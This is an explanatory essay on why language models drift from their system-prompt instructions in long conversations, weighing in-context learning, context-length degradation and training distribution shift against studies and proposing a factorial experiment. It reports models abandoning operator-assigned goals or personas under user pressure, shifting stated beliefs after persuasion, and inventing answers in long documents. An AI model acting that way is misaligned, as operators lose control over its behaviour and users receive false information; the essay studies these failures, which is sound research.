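Plain retrieval is close to solved in the best models. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results on a test that puts eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to one million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The similar requests are meant to act as distractors, so this kind of interference has become much less of a problem for the best models.

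Longer inputs still weaken other abilities. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-6 Astra, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall barely changed with length, but state tracking, such as working out which cup hides a ball after thousands of swaps, declined steadily. At 512,000 tokens, the strongest models often did no better than naive guessing on three state-tracking tasks, which they were told not to solve by writing code.

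Yen and colleagues also tested pattern learning, with tasks such as predicting a chess player's next move from a record of earlier games. More games provide more evidence, so scores should rise with length, but some rose at first and then fell. The learning explanation depends on this ability, so degradation can weaken the influence of the customer's jokes as well as the shop's instruction. The instruction is still more vulnerable, because it is a single old passage and there are dozens of jokes, many of them recent.

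Huang and colleagues got different results. Extending their tests from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the overall scores of 26 models by 24.3% on average, ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7. Some of this loss is an artefact, because they cut text out of the middle of any input that was too long for a model's window. The retrieval score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47, but it scored 98 out of 100 over the full range on learning from examples in the context. Length therefore damaged that model's use of single facts far more than its ability to pick up a repeated pattern, and a system prompt is more like a single fact. Its learning score may have stayed high because the tasks were simpler than predicting a chess master's moves.

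### From lost accuracy to changed behaviour

*SEQUOR* (2026) directly measured how well models followed constraints on their replies over 50 turns. Adherence fell in every version of the test, even the simplest, which set a single constraint at the first turn. When constraints were added or changed at random points, accuracy fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. These conversations grew in both length and content, so, like the shop's record, they don't show which one caused the decline.

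Two other findings are hard to explain by fading attention alone. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports that a model can state a rule correctly when asked about it and break it one turn later. The model could still access the rule, though a question that mentions a rule also directs attention to it. *DIAL* (2026) describes steering a model towards a concept by changing its internal state at every token, with no instruction at the start of the conversation. Compared with the same requests asked separately, the steering still weakened over ten turns, a decline that dilution of an early instruction cannot explain.

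*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off instead of growing without limit. This is weaker evidence against dilution than it may seem, because dilution would also produce a curve that looks flat late in a conversation. Under uniform attention, a 200-token prompt's share of attention falls by 10 percentage points as the context grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but by only 0.2 points as it grows from 20,000 to 25,000.

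Most of the evidence for degradation, however, is about accuracy. If a model adds three numbers wrongly after 30,000 spaces, it has become worse at arithmetic, but that is no reason to expect it to take up a new persona or abandon a goal. Keeping a formal tone takes no calculation, so a model may still do it at lengths where it gets sums wrong.

Failures that look like a change of character can have simpler causes. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), most models invented more answers as documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The rate for GLM 4.5 Air rose from 3% to 12%. With Chroma's long chat histories, Claude models instead declined to answer more often. Both kinds of model may simply have failed to find the relevant passage, even though the first looks less honest and the second more cautious. To show that length alone changes persona, values or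 goals, an experimenter has to pad the conversation with irrelevant text and then measure them directly.

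## The distribution-shift explanation: long chats unlike those seen in training

The distribution-shift explanation attributes drift to a gap in training. If developers taught a model to behave as an assistant using almost entirely short conversations, that training didn't determine how it should behave at turn 100.

### How a model becomes an assistant

Pretraining teaches a model to predict all kinds of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good replies to sample conversations. In preference tuning, it learns to make the better of two replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and a program or another model scores them.

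All these stages adjust the weights using only the conversations in the training set. SFT, for example, minimises

loss = −Σ log p(reply | conversation so far)

over the sample conversations. An 80-turn chat that isn't among them adds nothing to the sum, so the loss can be as low as possible whatever the model would do in that chat.

Suppose that every training sample with a formal system prompt ends after four exchanges, and that the assistant stays formal throughout. These samples fit the rule "stay formal as long as the system prompt requires it" and the rule "match the tone of your earlier replies" equally well, because the earlier replies were all formal. The two rules give different results only after something has disturbed the tone, which is more likely in a long chat. Models often generalise well beyond their training samples, and the distribution-shift explanation is only that they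 do so imperfectly.

### How long the training conversations are

Most conversations in the open collections with published figures are very short. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) analysed two of the largest open SFT collections. Of the 940,000 samples used to fine-tune the Tülu 3 models, 95% contain a single exchange. SmolTalk, built for small chat models, is 70% multi-turn, but the main source of its multi-turn mathematics and coding samples supplies conversations of only three turns.

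The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 302,406 SFT prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that average about 2.5 turns, going by the totals in *ReSURE* (2025). Olmo 3's developers also made two sets of 5,000 multi-turn prompts, which they used only for preference tuning. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) classifies these sets as "long-context reasoning" and gives their average prompt lengths as 817 and 730 tokens. In the furniture shop chat, 800 tokens is about three rounds, and the probe at turn 80 came after 9,750 tokens.

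An average can hide a few very long conversations. Published sequence lengths can also overstate how long the training conversations were. The *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, but each sequence was filled by joining separate samples.

Outsiders know much less about the leading commercial models. Djuhera and colleagues note that most of the post-training data behind leading models is not public, so outsiders generally can't tell where a model's trained range ends. Developers presumably train coding agents on very long sessions, but sessions full of code and test results may do little to prepare a model for a long casual conversation.

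### Length, turns and content

A chat can be unfamiliar to the model because of its length in tokens, its number of turns or its content. If a customer pastes in a 50,000-token catalogue and asks one question, only the token length is unusual. The model has to apply the system prompt across a distance that its post-training may never have covered. This explanation and the degradation explanation can both be true of the same failure. For example, the effect of distance that Du and colleagues found may come from a positional bias learned in training.

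A chat of eighty ten-word messages is only about 1,100 tokens long, but it has far more turns than most training samples. In such a chat, the distribution-shift explanation overlaps with in-context learning, because every round adds another of the assistant's replies for it to copy. Post-training may have suppressed the pretrained tendency to continue patterns, but only in short chats. In-context learning would then cause the drift, and distribution shift would explain why post-training didn't prevent it.

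Unfamiliar content includes tool logs and the words of another chatbot. It is also evidence about the situation. An assistant that turns terse after 20,000 tokens of error messages may have inferred that it is working with engineers. (Padding has a similar problem, since 30,000 spaces are also unfamiliar text.)

The assistant's earlier replies can also differ from those seen in training. In SFT samples, they are usually good replies written by a person or a stronger model. During real conversations, a model trained only on such samples has to continue from its own replies, including any mistakes in them. Self-conditioning may therefore be partly a result of distribution shift.

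### Two distinctive predictions

If distribution shift is the cause, drift should begin near the maximum chat length seen in training. That length has no special importance in the other two explanations. Uniform dilution reduces an instruction's share of attention fastest at the start of a chat, and the Bayesian crossover depends on how much contrary evidence has accumulated. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on chats of up to 5 rounds and another on chats of up to 40. In the same long conversation, the first should start to drift soon after round 5 and the second soon after round 40. The onset may be gradual, because the training data contains fewer chats near the maximum length.

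The other prediction is that training on long conversations should reduce drift even when the test context stays the same. A fair test needs a comparison model given as much extra training on short conversations, since more training in staying formal could reduce drift at any length.

### Training models to keep a persona

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to play a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner. They generated conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 lines between this character and a second model. A larger Llama judged whether each of the character's lines contradicted its assigned background, and the share of lines that passed became the reward. After training, that share was higher by a relative 37.6% for the patient, 20.6% for the student and 58.5% for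 the chat partner.

The results at each length fit the distribution-shift explanation less well than the overall gains do:

| Lines in the conversation | Patient, original model | Patient, after SFT | Patient, after reinforcement learning | Chat partner, original model | Chat partner, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 67% | 95% | 49% | 98% |
| 20 | 68% | 57% | 90% | 61% | 98% |
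| 40 | 64% | 47% | 88% | 67% | 97% |
| 60 | 57% | 52% | 88% | 71% | 99% |

The original model became less consistent in longer conversations only when playing the patient. Its consistency as the student barely changed with length, and as the chat partner it improved. Even for the patient, reinforcement learning added 22 points at 10 lines, compared with 31 at 60, so most of the benefit was a general improvement at playing the role.

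SFT on the same long conversations made the patient less consistent. If unfamiliarity with long conversations were the only problem, SFT should have helped. However, the models that wrote those conversations often broke character, so SFT also trained on examples of drift.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained and tested at the same lengths, so their tests could not show whether behavior changes beyond the trained range. They also let each model write its own side of the test conversations. A model that stays in character at line 5 has a more consistent history at line 55, so the models were compared on different contexts. Giving both models the same saved history would have removed this difference.

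A later study, *OSPD* (2026), fits the explanation better. In its method, the model practises on 40-turn conversations it generates itself, so that it learns to recover from its own mistakes. Between 10 and 60 turns, persona consistency fell from 88.2 to 83.0 with this method, from 86.0 to 74.0 with ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning, and from 82.0 to 60.0 with SFT. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 6.2 points to 23, as one would expect if training mattered most in long conversations. But we can't tell from the two endpoints alone whether the decline sped up after turn 40, where the practice conversations ended.

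### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The number of turns can matter even when there are only a few. In a test by Laban and colleagues (2025), the model receives a problem either all at once or one piece per turn. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which uses the same test, treats a model's single-message score as its ceiling because both versions contain the same information. Models typically keep only about 60% of their single-message accuracy when the problem arrives in pieces. They often answer too early and then fail to recover from the wrong answer.

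Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models on mathematics and coding problems split into up to five pieces. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer, except in a tenth of the training conversations, where they withheld some pieces and rewarded it for declining to answer. After training, Qwen3-8B kept 75.1% of its single-message accuracy when the problem came in pieces, up from 62.6%. Averaged over four kinds of task, accuracy rose by 10 points when the problem came in pieces but by less than 1 point when it came all at once. This is good evidence for distribution shift, because the gain was almost entirely in the format that training had made familiar. Accuracy also improved on two kinds of task that were not in the training data, database queries and actions.

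Other results from the same experiments complicate this. SFT on answers from Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro left the figure almost unchanged, at 62.7%. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning without a reward for declining to answer raised the score from 58.8% to 64.3%, and adding that reward raised it to 71.9%. More than half of the gain depended on the added reward. A model that waits to answer also keeps its own wrong guesses out of the history, so the benefit may come from less self-conditioning. These tests also measure accuracy, which may not drift the way a persona or a refusal does.

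### Does post-training make history matter more?

In a simple version of the distribution-shift explanation, a model in an unfamiliar context falls back on its pretrained habits, so the difference between a pretrained model and its post-trained version should shrink as the history grows. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. It compares the pretrained model, the version after SFT and a version after further preference or reward training in seven model families. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in games where individuals can gain by not cooperating. In one game, players either keep a point or put it in a pool that the game multiplies and shares equally. The players could see the results of either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

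Showing 40 rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by 1.2 points on average in the pretrained models, 8.1 points after SFT and 10.9 points after further training. The post-trained models already cooperated less than the pretrained ones, so the longer history widened the gap, contrary to the simple version's prediction.

The pretrained models are a poor baseline, though. With 40 rounds visible, three of the seven put their point in the pool at least 98% of the time at every payoff setting, and a fourth did so about 48% of the time, which looks like guessing. A model that doesn't respond to the game can't show much of a history effect. Only two pretrained models clearly cooperated less with a longer history. Post-training reduced that effect from 7.6 points to under 3 in InternLM2, but raised it from 6.0 points to 10.9 and then 19.7 in the Nemotron family. Post-training may have caused much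 of the average increase just by teaching models to use the record. There was also no length-matched control, so the effect could have come from the longer record's content or its length.

After SFT, SmolLM2, which was trained on the mostly multi-turn SmolTalk, lost 16.1 points of cooperation when it saw the longer history. The Tülu 3 model, trained almost entirely on single exchanges, lost 6.0. If practice with multi-turn chats were the main protection, SmolLM2 should have lost less. This evidence is weak because SmolLM2 is about a fifth the size of the Tülu 3 model, and the games presented past rounds as a record in the prompt rather than as chat turns.

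### Why successful training doesn't identify the cause

Suppose a developer trains the shop's assistant on hundreds of 80-turn chats, rewards it for staying formal, and finds that the drift disappears. The assistant may have become used to long chats, or it may have learned to discount what customers say. In the second case, the original drift would have come from in-context learning, even though training on long chats removed it. For example, if training cut the likelihood ratio of each contrary turn from 1.2 to 1.05, the crossover in the earlier Bayesian example would move from turn 38 to turn 142, after these chats end.

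Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes in tone or perspective, such as those of a patient who is improving in therapy. *MAIGO* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to answer from a messy history as it would from a cleaned-up one, which in effect teaches it to disregard some of its own earlier text.

Training could also strengthen the model's attention to old instructions, which would counteract degradation whether or not long chats had been unfamiliar. In other cases, the training changes what the model reads. The method in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) recovered up to 60 points of lost accuracy on school mathematics, but the model keeps a short memory that it rewrites at every turn, so the gain may come from not reading the full history.

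Even training aimed at something else can reduce the influence of history. In the Nemotron family, the next stage of training rewarded models for obeying explicit constraints on their replies. After that stage, a longer history lowered cooperation by 11.7 points, compared with 19.9 before it.

A more informative experiment would be to train the shop's assistant on long, uneventful chats about delivery times and then test it on the original banter. Those chats contain almost no contrary evidence, so if the assistant drifted less, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to learning to discount such evidence. But the assistant could still have learned to attend to its old instructions, and this test would not separate that from familiarity with long conversations.

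## What each explanation predicts as conversations lengthen and models improve

The learning and degradation explanations are easiest to compare on a single conversation. Suppose the furniture shop's instruction is 200 tokens long and each later turn adds 250. The turns are either all contrary, like the customer's jokes, or all irrelevant, like questions about delivery times. As before, the learning formula starts from odds of 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is formal and gives each contrary turn a likelihood ratio of 1.2. For degradation, we assume the simple case of uniform attention, where the instruction's share of attention after n turns is 200 / (200 + 250n).

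| Turns | Probability of "chatty", contrary turns | Probability of "chatty", irrelevant turns | Instruction's share of attention, either kind of turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| 40 | 60% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 160 | nearly 100% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

We can convert these figures into behaviour using the earlier rates, where a formal assistant offers an opinion on 2% of probes, a chatty one on 90%, and one with no instruction on 35%. With contrary turns, the learning formula then predicts opinions on about 3% of probes after 10 turns, 54% after 40 and 90% after 160.

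The degradation explanation needs a further assumption about how attention affects behaviour. If the instruction's influence is proportional to its share of attention, the rate is already 33% at turn 10 and can rise only to 35%. That is too fast, given that GPT-3.5 lost only 10% over eight rounds in Li and colleagues' experiment. But if the instruction works fully until its share drops below 3%, at about turn 26, the drift starts late, much as it does under the learning formula. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence. The comparison between contrary and irrelevant turns is much stronger evidence, because no assumption of this kind makes attention depend on what the turns are about.

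The distribution-shift explanation has no formula. If the training chats ended at turn 20, it predicts little drift at turn 10 and possibly a lot at turns 40 and 160, with either kind of turn.

### The predictions side by side

The table gives each explanation in its pure form, as if the other two contributed nothing.

| | Learning | Degradation | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of drift | Towards the behaviour that the conversation contains | Towards what the model does with no instruction | Not fixed in advance, though often towards habits from pretraining |
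| Variance | Chats with different content drift apart; answers to one probe vary most near the crossover | Chats of equal length drift about equally; answers become as varied as they are with no instruction | Erratic beyond the trained range, with large differences between models |
| Irrelevant text | No drift | As much drift as from any text of that length | Drift once the chat is longer than those in training |
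| Text that supports the instruction | Behaviour follows the instruction more closely | Drift, unless the text restates the instruction | Drift beyond the trained range |
| Greater capability | More drift in better in-context learners | Less drift in models that use long contexts better | Less drift only if training covered longer chats |

The direction of drift is a good test only when the model's default style differs from the style of the conversation. At the shop the two are similar, since an uninstructed assistant is already fairly chatty. A better case would be an assistant told to talk like a pirate, with a customer who writes like a lawyer. The assistant should become plain and friendly if the instruction loses its influence, but it should start writing like a lawyer if it learns from the customer.

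*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models with assigned personas over 100 turns. Cold personas became warmer in all three, and sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially in DeepSeek and GPT. Both kinds of persona moved towards the model's default manner, as the degradation explanation predicts. But if the messages they were answering were ordinary and polite, the learning explanation predicts much the same change.

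Conversations between different models separate the two directions better. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, and compared each model's last reply with the one it gave when debating a copy of itself. Models shifted towards their partners, some more than others. Claude Haiku drew other models into its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. Fading can't explain this part of the drift, just as it can't explain why Li and colleagues' chatbots took up their partner's system prompt.

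The row on supporting text is also hard to reconcile with degradation. If forty formal answers work like forty copies of the instruction, as a defender of degradation might argue, then the model is following the examples in its history, which is the learning explanation.

### Should better models drift more or less?

If drift comes from in-context learning, it should grow and start sooner as models improve, because a better model gets more information out of each turn. For example, if its likelihood ratio per contrary turn is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the crossover moves from turn 38 to turn 27. If drift comes from context-length degradation, it should disappear as models improve, because a model that makes good use of a long context should keep following its instruction.

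A better model may also give its instructions more weight. Suppose the better model still has a ratio of 1.3 but starts from odds of a million to 1. Its crossover then comes at turn 53, well after the weaker model's, even though it learns faster. Less drift in a better model is therefore compatible with the learning explanation.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found something like this combination. They told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock-trading job, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while seven newer models or model settings barely did. The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps as their own history. This time Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. The newer models were evidently better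 at resisting pressure from a user, but many still drifted when given a record of their own apparent drift.

Obedience to the system prompt also doesn't reliably predict which models will resist drift. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often but drifted in several of the other tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly obeyed the user but resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B.

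Comparisons between models of different sizes give conflicting results. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed scripted conversations to Google's Gemma 3 models and measured how the models' internal activations separated true answers from false ones. On questions about the conversation's topic, the separation reversed in the 27-billion-parameter model, reversed less strongly in the 12-billion one and hardly changed in the 4-billion one. The researchers could not tell whether size mattered or the smallest model was worse at using context. This distinction matters little for the learning explanation, which predicts more drift in models that are better at using context.

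*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also found more drift in larger models. Pairs of chatbots discussed 36 personal themes and answered psychological questionnaires as they talked. Of 40 questionnaire scales, 23 showed no significant change in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6 in the 70B model and 7 in the 405B model. The models in this comparison had no assigned persona, so there was no persona instruction to fade. Choi and colleagues think the larger models invented details about their lives and then treated them as facts, while the smaller ones often answered that they were an AI. This looks like learning from the context, but the smaller models' stability means little if they were declining to describe a personal life.

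Other results show the opposite trend or none:

- In *AMEL*, a history of earlier verdicts shifted GPT-5.2's judgements about half as much as GPT-4.1 Nano's. Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted more than the smaller Flash, though on much less data.
- *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), the source of the test that gives a model its problem in pieces, reports that strong models of that time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, lost as much accuracy as small ones. Extra reasoning did not help.
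- A September 2026 extension of *ContextEcho* found the most drift in Claude Opus 5, almost none in GPT-6 and an intermediate amount in Claude Fable 5.1.

DelusionEval found no size trend in delusion-linked behaviour, and Sinha and colleagues found that larger models were not immune to self-conditioning.

Comparisons between models of different sizes are unlikely to give tidy results, because such models usually differ in training too. A useful test has to measure both how much a model learns from each turn and how strongly it holds to its instruction. Bigelow and colleagues did this by fitting separate constants for the evidence and the prior odds.

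### Changed opinions after debate and reading

Geng and colleagues varied length, content and model, so their results are relevant to several rows of the table. In their debates and persuasion tests, each model began with its own view of a moral dilemma or a safety question, without instructions about which view to hold. Fading therefore can't explain why GPT-5 changed its stated view so often, because a model that lost track of the whole conversation would return to its original view.

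They also tracked GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet over 2 to 10 rounds of one-sided persuasion. The models' stated beliefs changed early and then settled, while their choices of action kept changing. The early change differs from the slow curve at the furniture shop, but an argument can be much stronger evidence than a joke, so fewer are needed. Two arguments with a likelihood ratio of 32 each can overcome odds of 1,000 to 1. The slower change in actions would fit if models held to their actions more firmly than to their opinions, though nobody predicted that.

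The reading experiment provides more evidence about length. The models answered 51 survey questions before and after reading political works, which were cut off at 80,000 words. For two conservative and two progressive works, Geng and colleagues compared the effects of reading 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer reading generally changed more answers with the conservative works, but with the progressive ones, answers changed early or not at all. The lengths were the same, so length alone can't account for the difference.

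On a 0–100 scale of agreement, Grok 4 moved 10 to 56 points away from its initial positions after each of the seven conservative works, but no more than 1.2 points in either direction after each of the seven progressive ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move further that way. If long texts simply made answers more random, a mostly progressive model would seem to become more conservative after both kinds of works, since random answers would be conservative half the time.

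The conservative works also differed in their effects, although the models' answers could have shifted equally far after each one. GPT-5 changed its answer to about 11 of the 51 questions after Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, but to only one after Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. Grok 4 changed its answer to 47% of the questions after Kirk and 20% after Burke.

Geng and colleagues also identified the sentences most closely related to each of ten survey questions. Removing up to 200 of them from the conservative works hardly reduced the effect on Grok 4, and the researchers concluded that a text's broader framing matters more than specific information. But when given only the ten most relevant sentences, Grok 4 still shifted in 76.7% of cases, compared with 90% for the full text. Ten sentences add very little length, so this is good evidence that the relevant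 content caused most of the shift. DeepSeek V3.1 shifted too little in all versions to show a clear pattern.

The experiment lacks a long text with no political content. The progressive works partly fill that gap, but some of them cover the same subjects as the survey questions, so a cookery book would have been a cleaner comparison.

The differences between models are harder to interpret:

| Model | Stated beliefs changed after debate | Stated beliefs changed after reading |
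|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 24.4% | 6.7% |

Geng and colleagues attribute the two open models' small shifts after reading to a limited ability to learn from long contexts. The learning explanation predicts that models with this limitation will shift less, but the researchers did not measure the ability, and DeepSeek shifted only slightly less than Gemini. In debate, DeepSeek changed its position far more often than Claude did. Debates are much shorter than books, so a model could learn well from debates but poorly from books. The open and closed models also debated different sets of dilemmas, which makes their debate scores hard to compare.

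### Why drift levels off

*Drift No More?*, the study in which drift levelled off, measures it as the divergence between a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, that reads the same history:

Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) log [qₜ(y) / pₜ(y)]

Here qₜ(y) is the probability that the test model gives to output y at turn t, and pₜ(y) is the reference model's probability. D is zero when the two agree completely. The paper then models its change from one turn to the next:

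Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The term g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder. If g is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence settles around an equilibrium D*, where the expected change is zero.

In the main test, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to keep to three bullet points, an academic tone and a word limit while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. The researchers fitted a straight line, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, and took −a/b as the equilibrium. They argue that a negative b indicates a force that pulls the model back toward it.

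| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 54% |

A negative slope can arise without any such force. If you roll a die repeatedly, a six is usually followed by a lower number and a one by a higher number, although nothing pulls the die towards 3.5. For independent random values around a fixed level, this regression has an expected slope of about −1 and explains about half the variance. Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and the 70B Llama gave almost exactly those figures. The slope of −2.44 is worse for the theory, because any slope below −2 implies swings that grow from turn to turn. But each line was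 fitted to only seven changes, so that slope is probably noise.

So the measurements support the simpler claim that divergence did not grow steadily over eight turns. Eight turns is short, though: in the furniture shop example, the learning formula gives a 0.4% probability of "chatty" after eight contrary turns, and the large change comes later. D also compares two models with the same history, so it would stay flat if the conversation changed both models' behaviour equally.

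In the paper's second test, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. Divergence again stayed within a fairly narrow band. Reminders of the goal lowered average divergence by 6–12%, although in the rewriting test reminders had slightly raised the 70B model's estimated equilibrium. Size gave no consistent advantage either, since the 70B Llama stayed closer to GPT-4.1 than the 8B Llama did in the rewriting test but was further from it in the customer test.

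Even a real plateau would fit more than one explanation. Under the learning explanation, drift stops once the model is practically certain what sort of conversation it is in. Under the degradation explanation, it stops once the instruction no longer has any influence. Under distribution shift, a model may settle into habits from its training. Ko and Geiping found that when copies of one model talked to each other, their replies became similar in a way characteristic of that model, across all sorts of topics and even without assigned sides. The similarity could come from a default that takes over, or from a style that the copies keep reinforcing in each other.

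A plateau can also begin very early, as it does in the coding sessions of *ContextEcho*. In *AMEL*, 5 earlier verdicts shifted the next one as much as 50 did, and the paper concludes that this does not fit gradual Bayesian updating. Fast updating might fit, if a few verdicts convince the model that the reviewer is strict and strict reviewers differ only slightly from others. But when *AMEL* examined token probabilities in two small models, histories full of "no" and histories full of "yes" both made "yes" more likely. If the models were learning from the verdicts, the two kinds of history should have had opposite effects.

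The level of the plateau is more informative than its existence. At the shop, fading alone would produce a plateau of about 35%, and learning would produce one of about 90%. The two explanations also predict different responses to new evidence. After 60 contrary turns, 22 formal turns with the inverse ratio would return the learning formula to even odds, but under uniform attention they would weaken the instruction further.

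## Designing an experiment that varies content and length separately

To compare contrary turns with irrelevant ones, an experimenter has to vary a conversation's content and length independently. The usual way is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the values chosen for two or more factors. The two basic factors here are the evidence dose and the total length.

### Four histories and one probe

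At the furniture shop, one round of conversation is about 250 tokens. Suppose the evidence is eight rounds of banter and the padding is made of rounds about delivery times. Four histories then cover all the combinations:

| History | Rounds of banter | Rounds of padding | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, neutral | 0 | 8 | 2,000 |
| Long, neutral | 0 | 40 | 10,000 |
| Short, evidence | 8 | 0 | 2,000 |
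| Long, evidence | 8 | 32 | 10,000 |

All four start with the same system prompt and end with the same probe.

The last history has to contain the same eight rounds of banter as the short one, with padding making up the rest of its length. Extending the banter to 40 rounds, the natural way to lengthen the conversation, would provide five times as much evidence as well as five times as much text, so any extra drift could come from either.

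Dilution also changes the proportion of banter, which makes up all of the short history but only 20% of the long one. No design can keep both the amount and the proportion of banter constant while the length changes. A fifth history, with 40 rounds of banter, helps to separate the effects of amount and proportion. It has the same proportion of banter as the short history and the same length as the diluted one. The *AMEL* experiments included all three versions: five biased verdicts alone, five among 45 balanced ones, and 50 biased verdicts.

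The position of the banter also matters because it determines how much padding separates the banter from the probe, from none if the banter comes last to all of it if the banter comes first. *AMEL* tested biased verdicts at the start, at the end and spread throughout. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, had small models look up a code number in a long text, and changed only the text around the relevant sentence while keeping the total length and the sentence's position fixed.

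### Reading the results

Suppose the assistant offers an opinion on these shares of probes:

| | Neutral | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5% | 20% |
| Long | 9% | 45% |

A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a single level of the other. Lengthening the history adds 4 points when it is neutral and 25 when it contains banter. Banter adds 15 points to a short history and 36 to a long one. The interaction is the difference between two simple effects of the same factor, which is 25 − 4 = 21 points for length and, equally, 36 − 15 = 21 for banter. Without an interaction, the cell for a long history with banter would be 20 + 4 = 24%.

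These results would rule out learning alone, which predicts no effect of length, and degradation alone, which predicts no effect of banter. A larger percentage-point effect of banter in long conversations would not by itself show that length makes the model more susceptible to banter, because an influence of the same strength changes a rate by more percentage points when the rate starts nearer 50%.

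On the Bayesian account, separate influences add up in log-odds, which means that they multiply the odds. The odds are 0.053 at 5% and 0.099 at 9%, so length multiplies them by 1.88. The short history with banter has odds of 0.25. In log-odds, the prediction for the last cell is:

ln 0.25 + (ln 0.099 − ln 0.053) = −1.39 + 0.63 = −0.76

This corresponds to about 32%. So 8 of the 21 points come from the choice of scale, and 13 remain.

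Those 13 points could be chance. With 100 answers per history, the 21-point interaction has a standard error of about 7 and looks reliable. In log-odds, however, the remaining gap is 0.56 with a standard error of 0.66. The experimenter would need about 570 answers per history to make the gap twice its standard error, even ignoring differences between conversations.

The scale could also still be wrong. If the model's answers are a mix of a formal assistant that gives an opinion 2% of the time and a chatty one that gives an opinion 90% of the time, as before, then additivity applies to the odds of the chatty assistant rather than the odds of an opinion. The prediction for the last cell then rises to 36%.

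If a gap survives both objections, length and banter strengthen each other. A fading instruction alone wouldn't explain this. If fading lowered the prior odds by a fixed factor, the effects would still add in log-odds. Each joke would have to have a larger effect in a long context than in a short one. That might happen if training had suppressed, only in short chats, the habit of copying earlier replies, as the distribution-shift explanation suggests. The interaction could equally be negative, because padding may dilute the banter as well as the instruction.

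### Turn count and authorship

A history of 10,000 tokens can be 40 rounds of 250 tokens or 10 rounds of 1,000. Turn count is therefore a third factor, and an experimenter can vary it by dividing the same amount of text differently. *MT-PingEval* (2026), a test of how well two models collaborate, gives each player a fixed number of tokens and changes the number of turns. For example, each player's 128 tokens can be one message of 128 or eight messages of 16. Adding turns this way makes each message shorter, and a model may copy that brevity.

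A fourth factor is whether the assistant's earlier replies come from the model under test, another model or the experimenter. *TurnWise* (2026), a test of multi-turn ability, has a strong model write the earlier replies, so that differences in the final answer reflect only the final turn. This makes comparisons between models fair, but it also removes each model's own mistakes from its history, and with them most of the self-conditioning that would happen in real use. To measure the effect of authorship, the experimenter has to keep the number of jokes and lapses equal across authors, because otherwise the model's own replies may differ from the others in content too.

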